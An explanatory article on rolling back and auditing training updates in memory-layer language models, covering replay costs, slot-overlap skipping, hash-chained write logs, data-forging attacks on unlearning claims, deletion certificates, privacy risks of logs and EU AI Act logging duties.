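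$$\mathbb{E}[K] = \frac{T+1}{m+1}, \qquad \frac{\mathbb{E}[T-K+1]}{T} = \frac{T+1}{T}\cdot\frac{m}{m+1} \approx \frac{m}{m+1}$$

The second expression is the expected share of the run that a replay must repeat if there is a checkpoint immediately before position $K$. It is 50% for one random text, 95.2% for 20, and 99.5% for 203. X deleted 1,013 texts from the 2.8-billion-parameter model's run, so the expected share was 99.9%. The first deleted text was in step 2, and the replay started from the checkpoint at step 0.

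Repeated passes through the data increase the amount of training that must be replayed. If a model sees each text once in each of five passes, a text first appears, on average, halfway through the first pass, so deleting even one text means repeating about 90% of the run on average.

Replay takes much less work when the deleted texts are close together and recent. On the smallest model, X deleted 203 late texts and could start from step 750 of 1,266, leaving 40.8% of the steps to replay. In the boiler example, the draft first appeared in the batch at step 4,101 of 5,000, so a replay would cover the last 18% of the run. Without the 17 affected steps, that is 883 batches, each with 64 texts of up to 512 tokens. X's Llama run, on a model of similar size, processed 20,000 texts of that length in about 29 minutes on one GPU. At that speed the company's replay would take about 80 minutes, which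 is manageable for one incident but not for daily deletion requests.

A team can also arrange its data to keep deletions close together. The SISA method splits the training data into shards and trains a separate model on each, so a deletion affects only the shards that contain the deleted examples. *IDSISA* (S K, Devarajan and colleagues, 2026) extends it by placing examples that are likely to be deleted together in the same shard. For a memory table, the equivalent would be to run all batches from one source back to back, so that withdrawing the source creates one gap in the run instead of many.

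### Can slots shorten the replay?

In the six-slot table, C kept its logged result because it had not read anything that A or B changed. The same reasoning might let a replay skip batches in a real memory-layer model. Nobody appears to have published or tested such a method, so the case for it rests on reasoning from how Lin and colleagues' model works. It has four premises:

- Training changes only the values of slots.
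- The optimizer is plain gradient descent, without momentum or weight decay.
- The keys and all the layers below the table stay fixed.
- The rule that selects slots, including its background counts, stays fixed.

If a later batch read no slot that A changed, its lookups return the same numbers with or without A, so its predictions, loss and gradients are also the same. A batch can write only to slots that it reads, so those slots also start from the same values. The update therefore produces the same values as in the original run, and the replay can copy them from the log.

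If the batch did read a slot that A changed, the replay has to run the batch again. Its new results may differ from the logged ones, which can affect the batches after it. The whole procedure would be:

1. Return to the state before A and make a list of the slots that A changed.
2. Go through the later batches in order. If a batch read no slot on the list, copy its logged results into the table.
3. Otherwise, run the batch again on the current table and add the slots it writes to the list.

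In the example, the list starts with slots 2 and 5. B read slot 5, so the replay reruns it and adds slot 6 to the list. C read only slot 1, so the replay copies its result. Copying is much less work than training. Even for a document batch, it moves about 41 MB, while a rerun processes up to 32,768 tokens.

S K and colleagues follow changes from shard to shard in a similar way. When they retrain a shard's model, it also learns from the outputs of models for unaffected shards. If someone later deletes an example from one of those shards, that example may already have influenced the retrained model. They prove that retraining every shard reachable through these links removes the deleted data from the whole system, for any sequence of deletion requests. They tested the method on small classifiers, the largest with about 11 million parameters.

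### How many batches a replay could skip

Suppose A changed 500 of one million slots and later batches read slots at random. A batch that reads 1,000 different slots would miss all 500 with probability $(1 - 0.0005)^{1000}$, or about 0.61. For a batch that reads 10,000, the probability is about 0.007. Lin and colleagues estimate that a batch reads between 1,000 and 100,000 slots, so the saving could range from useful to practically none.

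The 0.61 chance of skipping a batch applies only until the first rerun. That rerun lengthens the list to about 1,000 slots, which lowers the next batch's chance of being skipped to 0.37. A second rerun lowers it to 0.22. On these assumptions, the replay would skip only about three batches in total, however long the run was.

A replay can skip most of a 1,000-batch run only if any two batches very rarely share slots. If each later batch had a 0.1% chance of reading a slot that a given earlier batch had written, undoing the first batch would require rerunning about two later batches on average. If the chance were 1%, it would require rerunning about half the run.

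Real reads are not random. TF-IDF favors slots that a batch reads often and background text rarely reads, so most later batches should not read the slots that A changed. But TF-IDF can still select common slots. A slot that half of the 1,000 background batches read can outrank one that none of them read if the new batch reads it more than ten times as often. A single such slot among A's 500 could require rerunning about half of the later batches.

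There is also evidence that reads concentrate on part of the table. A model that Lample and colleagues trained with about one million slots used only 25.8% of them on a test set. If reads and writes were both limited to those slots, the probability that a batch with 1,000 reads misses all of A's 500 slots would be about 0.15 instead of 0.61. Normalizing the queries during training raised usage to 80.3%, which would raise the probability to about 0.55. Zhao and Jones also warn that only a small fraction of a sparse memory's slots may be used, and they train the keys to spread reads more evenly.

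A small table makes skipping almost impossible. Gupta and colleagues wrote to 512 of the 16,384 slots in each table at each step. Each token reads 64 slots per table, so if reads were random, even a single token would miss all 512 written slots in a given table only 13% of the time. They also suspect that their KL rule keeps selecting the same heavily read slots, which would increase the overlap.

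The closest measurements come from a table that finds rows by hashing tokens. Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, trained a 48-layer model on seven tasks in sequence, changing only the rows that each task's texts read. Wu points out that the model gives exactly the same result as before on a text that reads none of the changed rows, and the skip test relies on this.

Wu found that the model rarely read the changed rows on general text, but those reads still changed its internal vectors by 26% on math texts and 15% on code. Earlier tasks shared more rows with later ones, and performance on the earlier tasks fell about as much as with a continually trained LoRA adapter. Batches on unrelated subjects might therefore share few rows, while those on similar subjects would often need a rerun. Wu measured changes in internal vectors, not how often two batches share rows, so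 these results can't predict how many batches a replay could skip.

A researcher could measure how many reruns Lin and colleagues' model needs without any training, because the slots that a text reads never change. They could run each batch through the model as far as the lookup, save the read set, and apply the selection rule to find the slots that the batch would write. They could then follow the three-step procedure on these lists, starting from each batch in turn, and count the reruns. For the trivia run, this means processing about four million tokens and comparing about 500,000 pairs of batches.

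Skipping might still be possible with a high overlap, because a team could refuse to write to any slot that more than a few background batches read. This rule might make new facts harder to learn, since it would sometimes exclude slots that the facts need.

### When the premises fail

If training changes anything that every text uses, no later batch's logged result can be reused, so none can be skipped when replaying the variant that Gupta and colleagues trained with adjustable scaling numbers. Training the keys would have a similar effect. Slots share half-keys, and every lookup compares its query with all the half-keys, so a batch that read none of A's slots could read different slots in a rerun.

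Momentum and weight decay would make the procedure harder, though still possible. With AdamW, part of A's gradient stays in the running averages and keeps moving A's slots during later steps. The replay would therefore have to redo the optimizer's arithmetic for every slot on the list at each step, even when it skipped that step's batch. It would also need the running averages from before A, along with the old values.

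Gupta and colleagues also clip gradients, scaling down any that exceed a certain size. This does not affect the skip test, because the scaling depends only on the batch's own gradients. But deleting one text from a mixed batch may change the scaling of the remaining texts.

The test works with memory layers at several depths if the log contains the read sets. A batch that read no changed slot in the lowest table sends the same vectors upward, so it reads the same slots in the next table, and so on up to the top. But nobody could measure the overlap before training. A rerun might also write to different slots than the original batch. The replay would then have to keep the earlier values of any slots that only the original batch wrote, and add those slots to the list of changed slots.

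A can also affect later batches through the selection rule. If a team updates the background counts after each batch to protect what the model has just learned, A's reads affect the ranking for every later batch, even one that shares no changed slots with A. The replay would then have to recompute each ranking, which is easy if the log contains the read counts, and rerun any batch whose selected slots had changed.

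Under the four premises, the text of each batch is also fixed. Lin and colleagues trained on paraphrases and synthetic texts. If a company used the model it was updating to write such texts, A could influence the wording of a later batch even if the two shared no slot. The company would then have to decide whether to regenerate those texts.

Copied results are exact on any machine, but reruns are exact only in the original environment. If a company has replaced its GPUs since the original run, the reruns would round differently, and the final table would be close but not identical to the never-written state. To test the skipping procedure, a researcher could compare its result with a full replay on the same machine, as X compared replays with a reference run. Any difference in the stored numbers would mean that one of the premises was false or the program had a bug.

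## Whether the log can be trusted and what it reveals

Every way of undoing an update relies on the log. If someone changes a slot without logging it, a reviewer may attribute an answer to the wrong batch, and a replay will leave the change out. A reviewer therefore needs to know whether the log lists every write, whether anyone has altered it, and whether its source labels are true, since a complete and unaltered log can still name the wrong source.

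### Finding writes that the log leaves out

An auditor can fairly easily check a memory table's log for missing entries. The auditor takes a copy of the table from before logging began, applies every logged change in order, and compares each row's hash with the hash of the same row in the table in use. SHA-256, a common choice, turns a row of any length into 32 bytes. Nobody has found two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, so rows with matching hashes can be treated as identical. Engram's hashes are much shorter, and different phrases can share a row number. The SHA-256 hashes for a million rows take up 32 MB, compared with 4.1 GB for the table.

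In the six-slot example, suppose someone raises slot 4 from 0 to 0.2 after batch C without logging it. The rebuilt table still has 0 there, so the hashes differ and the auditor knows which row to examine. The mismatch doesn't show who changed the row, when or why, and the cause may be innocent, such as weight decay on unselected rows.

An unlogged change is harder to find if a later batch rewrites the slot. Suppose someone raises slot 5 from 0.3 to 0.4 between batches A and B without logging it. B then moves the slot halfway to 0.7, and the logger saves 0.4 as the old value and 0.55 as the new one. If the auditor rebuilds the table by copying in the logged new values, slot 5 ends at 0.55, which matches the actual table. The auditor can find the change only by comparing A's new value, 0.3, with B's old value, 0.4.

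A log that stores only old values can't reveal this gap. A reader would assume that A left the value of 0.4 recorded in B's entry, and would attribute a change of 0.4 to A instead of 0.3. The logger can prevent this error by also saving a hash of each row after the write, which adds 32 bytes to the roughly 4 KB already saved for that row.

The logger also has to rescan the whole table periodically, since a program that rehashes only the rows it has changed will miss changes made by another program. Someone could still change a slot and change it back between two scans. Keys, gates and dense weights need a hash too, because altering them affects answers even if the stored values stay the same. Reads leave the table unchanged, so no one can detect a missing read record by checking the table. A company can use this check to show that its list of writes is complete, but not its list of answers.

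### Making alterations visible

A hash chain is the usual protection against someone editing old entries. The program computes each entry's hash from the entry's content and the hash of the entry before it. If someone changes the source named in A's entry, A's hash no longer matches. If they recalculate it, B's hash no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log. An ordinary checksum, like the one in X's 32-byte records, catches accidental damage, but someone can alter a record without changing the checksum.

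A hash tree lets an auditor check whether a table has been altered. The program hashes every row, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. For a table of about a million rows, this takes 20 rounds. Anyone who has the root can check a single row with 20 other hashes, or 640 bytes, without seeing the rest of the table. When two versions of a table differ, an auditor can find an altered row by comparing their trees from the root down and following the hashes that don't match.

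A digital signature shows who vouched for an entry. The signer uses a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. This stops outsiders from forging entries, but the holder of the private key can still sign false ones.

An operator who controls the log, the hashes and the key can change A's source, recalculate every later hash and sign the result again. For a few thousand entries this takes less than a second, and the new chain is as valid as the old one. The operator can also delete the last hundred entries, because a shortened chain is still valid.

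Someone outside the company therefore has to hold a copy of the latest hash. If the boiler company sent its latest hash to its insurer every evening, it could not rewrite its 12 May entries on 20 May without leaving evidence, but it could still write a false entry on 12 May itself.

### A framework for audit trails

Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, apply hash chains to the whole life of a language model. They want organizations to be able to find out which version was live when something went wrong, what had changed and who had approved it. Their trail combines technical events with human decisions:

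| Part of the model's life | Examples of events | What the trail stores |
|---|---|---|
| Training and evaluation | Start of finetuning, saved checkpoint, evaluation | Code version, dataset version, settings, scores |
| Deployment | Release to some users, change of prompt template, return to an older version | The settings that affect answers |
| Operation | User request, triggered safety filter, incident | Hashes, redacted summaries and pointers to fuller logs |
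| Human decisions | Approval, waiver of a control, formal statement about the data | Who decided, why, and under what conditions |

The architecture has a layer that captures events, one that stores them in an append-only log, and one that lets auditors search and verify them. Every event has the same core fields, including a time, an actor, identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, and two hashes for the chain. An industry could add its own rules, such as requiring approval before any release.

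Ojewale and colleagues also published a small Python library as a proof of concept. It attaches to a common training program, a web server that answers requests, and a command-line tool where staff enter their decisions. It writes every event to one text file, chained with SHA-256, and a verifier replays the chain and reports the position of the first mismatch. They state that replaying the chain also confirms that nobody has truncated the log, but this is true only if the auditor knows the latest hash from another source. They do suggest lodging hashes with an outside timestamping service.

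The paper illustrates its framework with two invented cases, a bank's mortgage assistant and a program that drafts doctors' notes, and leaves field tests to others. It also points out that a trail shows the order of events but not which event caused which.

The framework's events are much coarser than slot changes. A training run produces events for its start, evaluations and checkpoints, but not for individual update steps. A team could add one event per step containing the hash of that step's slot entries. For Lin and colleagues' document run, these hashes would take about 58 KB, and the team could store the 75 GB of old values elsewhere.

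### When the source label is false

Hashes protect a false label as well as a true one. If the employee who uploaded the draft boiler manual had entered "final manual, manufacturer's website" as its source, the program would still have hashed the draft correctly, the chain would be intact and the signature would be valid. These checks would prove only that nobody had changed the false label since 12 May.

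The company needs evidence from outside the log to test the label. It could download the manual from the manufacturer and compare hashes, provided the website still offers the same version. The manufacturer could also sign its manuals. A second employee could confirm the source, and the log would then show whom to ask if the label proved wrong.

The text itself is easier to test. An auditor can take the table as it was before step 4,107, rerun the step with the logged texts, and compare the result with the logged changes. If the company had trained on other texts, the changes would normally differ. At the speed assumed earlier for replay, rerunning all 5,000 steps would take about seven and a half hours. A random sample of 100 steps would be much quicker to rerun, but it would have only about a 29% chance of including any of the 17 steps that taught the wrong limit.

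A rerun can't test the source, though, because the same text under another name produces exactly the same numbers.

### Why a clean log doesn't prove removal

A log's reliability matters more when a company claims to have removed someone's data. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that neither the model nor a plausible training log can prove such a claim. Different datasets can produce the same weights, so the weights alone can't show whether a particular record was in the training data.

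In a scheme called proof of learning, the model's owner logs checkpoints, batches and settings, and a verifier reruns the training steps. Because rounding differs between machines, the verifier accepts any result within a small distance of the logged checkpoint. Thudi and colleagues point out that an owner can exploit this tolerance, which they call forging, to claim that the model never used a particular data record. The owner keeps the checkpoints, replaces each batch that contains the record with another that produces nearly the same update, and presents the edited log as proof.

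Their proof that forging is possible relies on averaging. In plain gradient descent, an update is the average over the $b$ examples in a batch. If $g$ is the update from a random batch, $\mu$ the average update over all possible data, and $\sigma^2$ the total variance between single examples, then

$$P(\lVert g - \mu\rVert \ge \varepsilon) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{b\,\varepsilon^2}$$

With $\sigma^2 = 1$ and 1,000 examples per batch, an update has at least a 90% chance of being within 0.1 of $\mu$. The updates from two independent batches therefore have at least an 81% chance of being within 0.2 of each other, even if the batches share no examples. Larger batches tend to produce closer updates.

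Thudi and colleagues also tried forging on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. They drew random batches that did not contain the target image and kept the one whose update came closest to the original. With 1,000 images per batch, the checkpoint from the forged step typically differed from the recorded one by about one millionth.

Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, tested whether a careful verifier would accept the errors that forging attacks produce. They reran honest training steps on four small networks to measure the rounding noise, then compared it with the errors of published attacks. When an attack replaced a whole batch, its error was at least 10,000 times the largest noise with 4-byte numbers and about 100 times with BF16. Replacing a single example was harder to detect, and in batches of 100 with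 BF16 the error was sometimes no larger than the noise.

The verifier's hardware matters too. Rerunning a step on the same type of GPU with deterministic settings gave no error, so any difference would be suspicious. On a different GPU, the error for the digit network rose to about one millionth. A verifier who had set the error limit from tests on a single machine would have rejected an honest owner.

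Nobody appears to have tried forging the log of a memory-layer model. The slots should make forgery harder, because the selection rule would have to pick the same 500 or 10,000 slots for a substitute batch, and that batch would have to produce nearly the same change in each. Lin and colleagues fill each batch from one source, which should also make forgery harder, since the owner would have to replace every text in the batch. But an owner who has another source with the same wording could name that source instead.

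Thudi and colleagues conclude that the only checkable claim a company can make is about the procedure it followed. X accepts the same limit for exact replay, which can show that a program reached its intended state, but not that its history can be determined from the resulting weights. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2025) states that no earlier unlearning method lets users audit the procedure.

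Cryptography may help close this gap. *zkUnlearner* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove that it ran a computation correctly without revealing the data. The framework includes a formal definition of forging and defenses against two published attacks. Such a proof would not show that a source label is true, because a company can run the right computation on mislabeled text.

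### Certificates that expire

Even a true claim of removal may hold only for a while. Ramesh (2026), in *What a Deletion Certificate Covers, and Where It Expires*, studies a memory that gives each stored entry a weight and answers with a weighted average. Many entries have a weight of exactly zero, so deleting one leaves every current answer unchanged, and the proof of this serves as a certificate.

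Ramesh then built a memory with three entries, one of which had zero weight. Deleting that entry changed the output by less than one part in a hundred million, which he attributes to rounding. But after he added a distant fourth entry, recalculating the weights from the full history gave the deleted entry a weight of 0.033. The memory without it gave slightly different scores from one that had kept it. The certificate was correct only for the memory as it stood before the addition.

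A company with a memory table could make a similar mistake by leaving traces of the draft manual in some slots because none of its test questions reads them. A customer's new question may read those slots the next day. In a model with memory at several depths, a write to a lower table could even cause one of the old test questions to read them. A removal certificate should therefore name the log step at which it applies, the state the company was aiming for, and the copies it doesn't cover, such as backups.

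The program that carries out a deletion also needs checking. In Ramesh's first test, 14 of 80 sequences of deletions and additions failed before the end. The update program returned weights outside the allowed limits 204 times without reporting an error. Ramesh then added a step that checks each new state before using it. If the state fails, the program recalculates it from scratch, and if that fails too, it keeps the old state and refuses the request. All 5,120 operations then succeeded, 84 of them after recalculation. The entries were synthetic, but a company could apply the same rule to corrected rows held in a separate table, as in a review before release.

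### What the log gives away

A log with old values can preserve what a rollback should have removed. After the company subtracts batch A from the six-slot table, the log still records that A added 0.4 to slot 2 and 0.3 to slot 5. Anyone with the log can add these amounts back and ask the model about A's content.

Deleting A's entry isn't enough, because B's entry records the old value of slot 5 as 0.3, which is A's whole change. In the boiler example, each of the roughly 89,000 later changes to the slots from step 4,107 may contain a trace of the draft. After a full replay, the company can discard the old log from the first removed step onward and keep the replay's log. After a subtraction, it has to purge the old values from every affected entry.

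A log that lists only slot numbers can still help someone check whether a certain text was in a batch. In Lin and colleagues' model, a text always reads the same slots, so someone can run it through the model and compare its slots with the logged write set. Nobody has measured how reliable this check is. Logged changes to the slots' values may reveal more. Ligeng Zhu and colleagues showed in 2019 that an attacker can reconstruct images and short texts from the gradient of a training step, and under plain gradient descent a logged change is a multiple of the gradient.

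Identifiers can also expose people. X's replay plan can keep the identifiers of deleted texts to mark where they used to be. If those identifiers are names or customer numbers, the plan becomes a list of people who asked for deletion. Hashing them doesn't help much, since anyone can hash all one million six-digit customer numbers in about a second and look for a match. A keyed pseudonym, which is a code calculated from the identifier and a secret key, is safer. The same person always gets the same code, but outsiders can't test guesses without the key.

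Removing an entry to purge it would break the hash chain. The program can avoid this by encrypting each batch's values and texts with a separate key and chaining only the encrypted form. To purge a batch, the company destroys its key. The chain can still be verified, and copies in old backups become unreadable too. Affected old values in later entries need their own keys, or the company also has to destroy the keys of the later batches that contain them.

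Every protective measure makes later audits harder:

| Measure | What it hides | What a later auditor can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying the values of a removed batch | Content that the rollback should have removed | Run the put-back test on that batch, or rebuild the table from its original starting point |
| Destroying the batch's texts | What the person wrote | Rerun the step, or read what the model learned |
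| Replacing names with keyed pseudonyms | Identities, from anyone without the key | Find a person's batches if the company loses the key |
| Deleting all values after a fixed period | Content of old batches | Undo or test any update older than the limit |

An outside auditor can prevent some of the loss by checking the rollback before the purge and signing the result. The company would then save the hash of the corrected table as a new starting point for the completeness check. Later auditors would have to rely on the signed statement for everything before that point.

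Ojewale and colleagues recommend logging as little personal content as possible and recording who looks at the logs. They also warn against using the logs to watch workers or users.

### What European law asks for

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring once the system is in use. The article doesn't mention weights, training batches or memory slots, so a company could probably comply without a slot-level write log. Such a log would still be useful evidence if a memory update after release counted as a substantial modification.

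According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

The Act also sets a minimum period for keeping the automatic logs, generally six months, unless other laws, especially on data protection, provide otherwise. A company that includes its write log among these records therefore can't simply choose a shorter limit. But the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their personal data erased, which can include personal data in a log.
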